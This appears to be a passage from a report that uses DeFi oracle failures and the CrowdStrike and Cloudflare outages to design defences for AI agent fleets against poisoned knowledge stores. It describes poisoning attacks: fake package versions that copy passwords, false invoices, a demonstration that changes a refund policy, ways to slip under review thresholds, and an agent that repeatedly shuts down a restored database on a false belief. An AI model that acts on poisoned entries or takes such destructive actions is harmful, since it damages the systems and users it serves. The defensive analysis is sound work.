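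In March 2026, a maximum caused losses on the lending platform Aave. It applied to wstETH, a token that represents ether deposited to help run Ethereum and that slowly gains value against ordinary deposited ether (stETH) as it earns rewards. To stop attackers from inflating this exchange rate, Aave calculates the highest rate it will accept from a reference rate, the date of that rate, and the most the rate could have grown since. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an update went wrong:

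1. Software outside the blockchain set out to replace the old reference rate of 1.1572 with 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier.
2. A separate safety limit allowed the reference rate to rise by only 3% every three days, so it reached only 1.1919.
3. No such limit applied to the date, which moved to seven days earlier as planned.
4. From this mismatched pair, the contract calculated a maximum of about 1.1939, which was below the real rate.

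Aave therefore undervalued wstETH by 2.85%. Liquidators closed out positions worth about $26 million in 34 accounts whose margins were too small, and gained about 499 ether. The platform's depositors lost nothing, and Aave planned to compensate the borrowers. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) adds that this was the first update from a newly deployed automated agent, and that simulating it beforehand would have exposed the fault. LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk, was asking for the power to co-sign such updates, but its point about simulation holds regardless, because anyone could have compared the calculated maximum with the current rate.

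A knowledge store could likewise send unusually large changes to a reviewer. A jump from version 4.2.0 to 99.0.1 would trigger this rule, though an attacker who knew about it would choose 4.2.1 to avoid it. The Aave case also suggests accepting or rejecting each record as a whole, because holding back only a new version number could leave the old number paired with the wrong download address.

### Caps on borrowing and on actions

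A borrowing cap limits how much of a token users may borrow, whatever the oracle reports. In an emergency in March 2026, Aave cut the caps on borrowing wstETH in the two affected markets to a single token. This also stopped honest borrowers from taking out new wstETH loans. Four days later, ACI and Chaos Labs' *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the old caps of 180,000 and 70,000.

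Platforms can also cap the total they lend against one kind of collateral. If Nostra had capped loans against its own token at $500,000, the attack of September 2026 could not have taken $3.5 million, however wrong the price was. A cap works even if nobody detects the error, so it is useful against attacks that nobody has thought of.

The equivalent for agents is to limit what retrieved text may trigger. An owner could let entries inform answers but not start payments, change permissions or install software. Louck's scheme enforces such a rule for an agent with its own memory.

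Limiting each agent separately can still allow a large loss across the fleet. If every agent may spend $50 without approval, a false invoice that reaches 1,000 agents can cost $50,000. Mango Markets made a comparable mistake when it assessed each wallet separately. A fleet needs a limit that counts all its agents together, such as a rule that at most 50 machines an hour may install a version the company has not used before. This rule would also delay an urgent security fix, which would take 20 hours to reach 1,000 machines.

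### Dispute periods and votes

Some oracles accept a report unless somebody objects in time. The prediction market Polymarket has settled many of its questions this way, through a service called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges it within a set period, commonly two hours, the answer stands. A challenger must also put down a deposit, and if the dispute persists, holders of UMA's token vote on it. This takes little effort when everyone agrees, but a wrong answer can stand if nobody is watching, and the vote may also go wrong.

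In March 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The question drew about $7 million in trading. The token holders voted to settle it as "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted users' expectations but refused refunds.

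A second dispute that year was over what counts as a suit. Traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July. He appeared in June in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, but voters settled on "no". More voters or larger deposits would not have removed the ambiguity. Voting by tokens also lets people buy influence. UMA penalises those who vote with the minority, which gives voters a reason to predict the majority's answer as well as to find the right one.

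A knowledge store could publish each new entry as provisional and let contributors or agents object before it took effect. Unlike the NEST oracle, the store would have to create an incentive to correct errors, perhaps by paying successful challengers from the deposit of whoever submitted the false entry. Requiring deposits from challengers too would discourage attackers from disputing true entries to delay them. But deposits would also deter honest volunteers, on whom most public stores depend, and someone would still have to judge the disputes.

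### A second source for risky actions

After the LUNA losses, Venus planned to monitor its price feeds, switch to a fallback when a feed stopped or strayed too far, and pause the affected market if no fallback was available. According to the security company OpenZeppelin, the design Venus later built fetches prices from several oracles, and a separate contract checks whether they are trustworthy before the platform uses one of them.

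An agent could apply the same rule before any action that is risky or hard to reverse. Before installing version 99.0.1 of the identity-client library, it would look for that version in the company's package registry. If the version was missing, the agent would stop and report the conflict. Checking every fact twice would be slow, but few facts lead to risky actions. If 1,000 agents each look up 50 facts a day and one lookup in 50 leads to an installation, the fleet needs 1,000 extra checks a day instead of 50,000.

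The second source has to be independent of the first, so another agent's note doesn't help if its information came from the same store. The agent also has to check the right fact. If the attacker has uploaded a package called identity-client 99.0.1 to the registry, a lookup will correctly show that the package exists, so the agent needs to check who published it as well.

Kwon's small test with a staff directory is weak evidence in favour of such rules. In a fleet, an attacker who disabled the second source could stop every agent that depended on it, a problem the test did not include.

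### Staged release

Two large failures show what can happen when data reach every machine at once, though neither involved an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million of them crashed. The update contained only patterns that the software used to recognise suspicious behaviour, not program code.

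CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. This type of pattern was defined with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never read the missing value. One of the new patterns required something specific there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automated checker had approved the pattern because it was built to expect 21 values. The test patterns had also accepted anything in the 21st field.

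CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), pattern updates skipped these stages. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Since it crashed computers soon after they received it, releasing it to a few hundred first would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such updates to successive groups of machines, with a period of observation before each wider release, and lets customers decide when and where to deploy them.

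Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query produced a file of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the software could handle. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine on its network, and the software failed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages.

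The cause was hard to find because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated. The network recovered and failed again, and engineers initially suspected an attack. Just over three hours after the trouble began, they stopped producing the file and distributed an older copy by hand, which restored most traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released software gradually, starting with its own employees' traffic, but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. Another such change on 5 December disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

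Both companies had treated code as dangerous and data as harmless. A knowledge entry is data, but it can change a fleet's behaviour as much as a new program would. An owner could release each entry to ten agents first, then 100, then all 1,000, and return to the previous version if anything went wrong.

Staging works best when errors are obvious. Cloudflare's bad file crashed the newer version of its software. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block automated traffic turned away many real people. A monitor that counted only crashes would have missed the wrong scores, and it would also miss a package that works normally while it copies passwords. The first ten agents would therefore need active checks, such as a comparison with the official release page. Even without these checks, staging limits how many machines are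 exposed before someone discovers the problem another way. Using several models in the first group would make it less likely that all ten agents miss the same problem.

Staging slows down good updates too, which is a serious drawback for companies racing attackers. Cloudflare still concluded that near-instant release was rarely necessary. In May 2026, it reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback, and that software that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. It expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic. Falling back on old data suits a list of traits that changes little from hour to hour. But old data caused the loss with LUNA, so a store's operators would need to decide for each kind of entry whether an outdated value is safer than none.

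### Copies that survive deletion

Withdrawing a bad entry stops more agents from receiving it but does not repair those that already have it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but it took ten days to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online. The false text can also remain in a knowledge store after the entry is withdrawn, because retrieval software usually searches a processed copy of the documents instead of the originals.

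Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge base contamination"), demonstrated this with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days. An outside editor changed this to 180 days, and the system added the change to its searchable copy without review. Eric ran five queries in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Current policy in the source records | Queries that retrieved the false policy |
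|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| After the change | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| False version revoked, searchable copy not rebuilt | 30 days | 5 of 5 |
| False version revoked, searchable copy rebuilt | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

In the third condition, an administrator who looked at the source records would have thought the problem was solved. The 20 runs demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because Eric deliberately left the copy out of date and the search always returned the same result for the same contents. In practice, a failed rebuild or a long-lived cache could cause the same delay. The useful test after a revocation is therefore to repeat the query that returned the false entry and inspect what reaches the model.

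Other copies need different treatment:

| Where the false claim survives | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| Search index | Remove the passage or rebuild the index |
| Caches and backups | Clear them, and check old backups before restoring them |
| Summaries and agents' notes | Find everything based on the entry, then delete or rewrite it |
| Contexts of running agents | Restart the agents, or correct them explicitly |
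| Project files and installed software | Search the machines and remove what the agents added |

The first two are routine engineering. Agents' notes are harder to clean, because an agent may have reworded the claim so much that a search for the original text will not find it. With a record of which agents retrieved the entry, the owner would at least know whose notes to check.

### Rolling back beliefs

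*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to remove such derived claims. In the paper's example, a brief network fault leads an agent to conclude that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts it down and notes that all traffic should go to Database-1. Engineers restore Database-3, but the agent reads its notes and shuts it down again.

Their system keeps a permanent log of observations and stores the agent's conclusions, which they call beliefs, separately. Each belief carries a list of the observations and earlier beliefs that it rests on, so the beliefs form a graph. When someone identifies a false premise p, the rollback has three steps:

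1. Trace: the software finds every belief that depends on p, directly or through other beliefs.
2. Prune: it makes p and all of these beliefs inactive.
3. Repair: if a pruned belief also had valid support, a model tries to derive it again from that support alone. If this succeeds, the belief returns with a new list that leaves out p.

Agent A's note about identity-client 4.2 came from a forum post, and agent B's note relied on agent A's. Once someone marks the post as unreliable, the software deactivates both notes. If agent B had also read the library's source code, the software could derive agent B's note again from the code. Beliefs that never depended on the post stay as they were. Wiping the agents' memories would remove the false claim too, but it would also erase everything else they had learned.

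He and Yu prove that after a rollback, no active belief rests on p unless the system has derived that belief again from other evidence. This follows almost directly from the steps, but it requires a complete list of what each belief relied on. If agent B used the note without listing it, B's own note would survive. The system asks the model to report which parts of its input mattered, and the model can leave something out. Someone also has to discover that p is false, and an attacker who could get a true premise marked as false would erase everything built on it.

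The evidence comes from one simulation of a cloud service with 100 components and five agents running on older models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers, He and Yu, injected network faults that made databases seem to have crashed. When they restored only the affected systems, the agents repeated their mistakes an average of 6.4 times per fault. When they also rolled back the beliefs, the average was 0.15. They call these results illustrative because they kept no repeated trials and did not save the exact prompts or model settings.

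Rolling back a belief does not reverse what an agent did because of it. A database can be restarted, but if the fake identity-client package has already sent out passwords, the company has to replace every password the affected machines could read.
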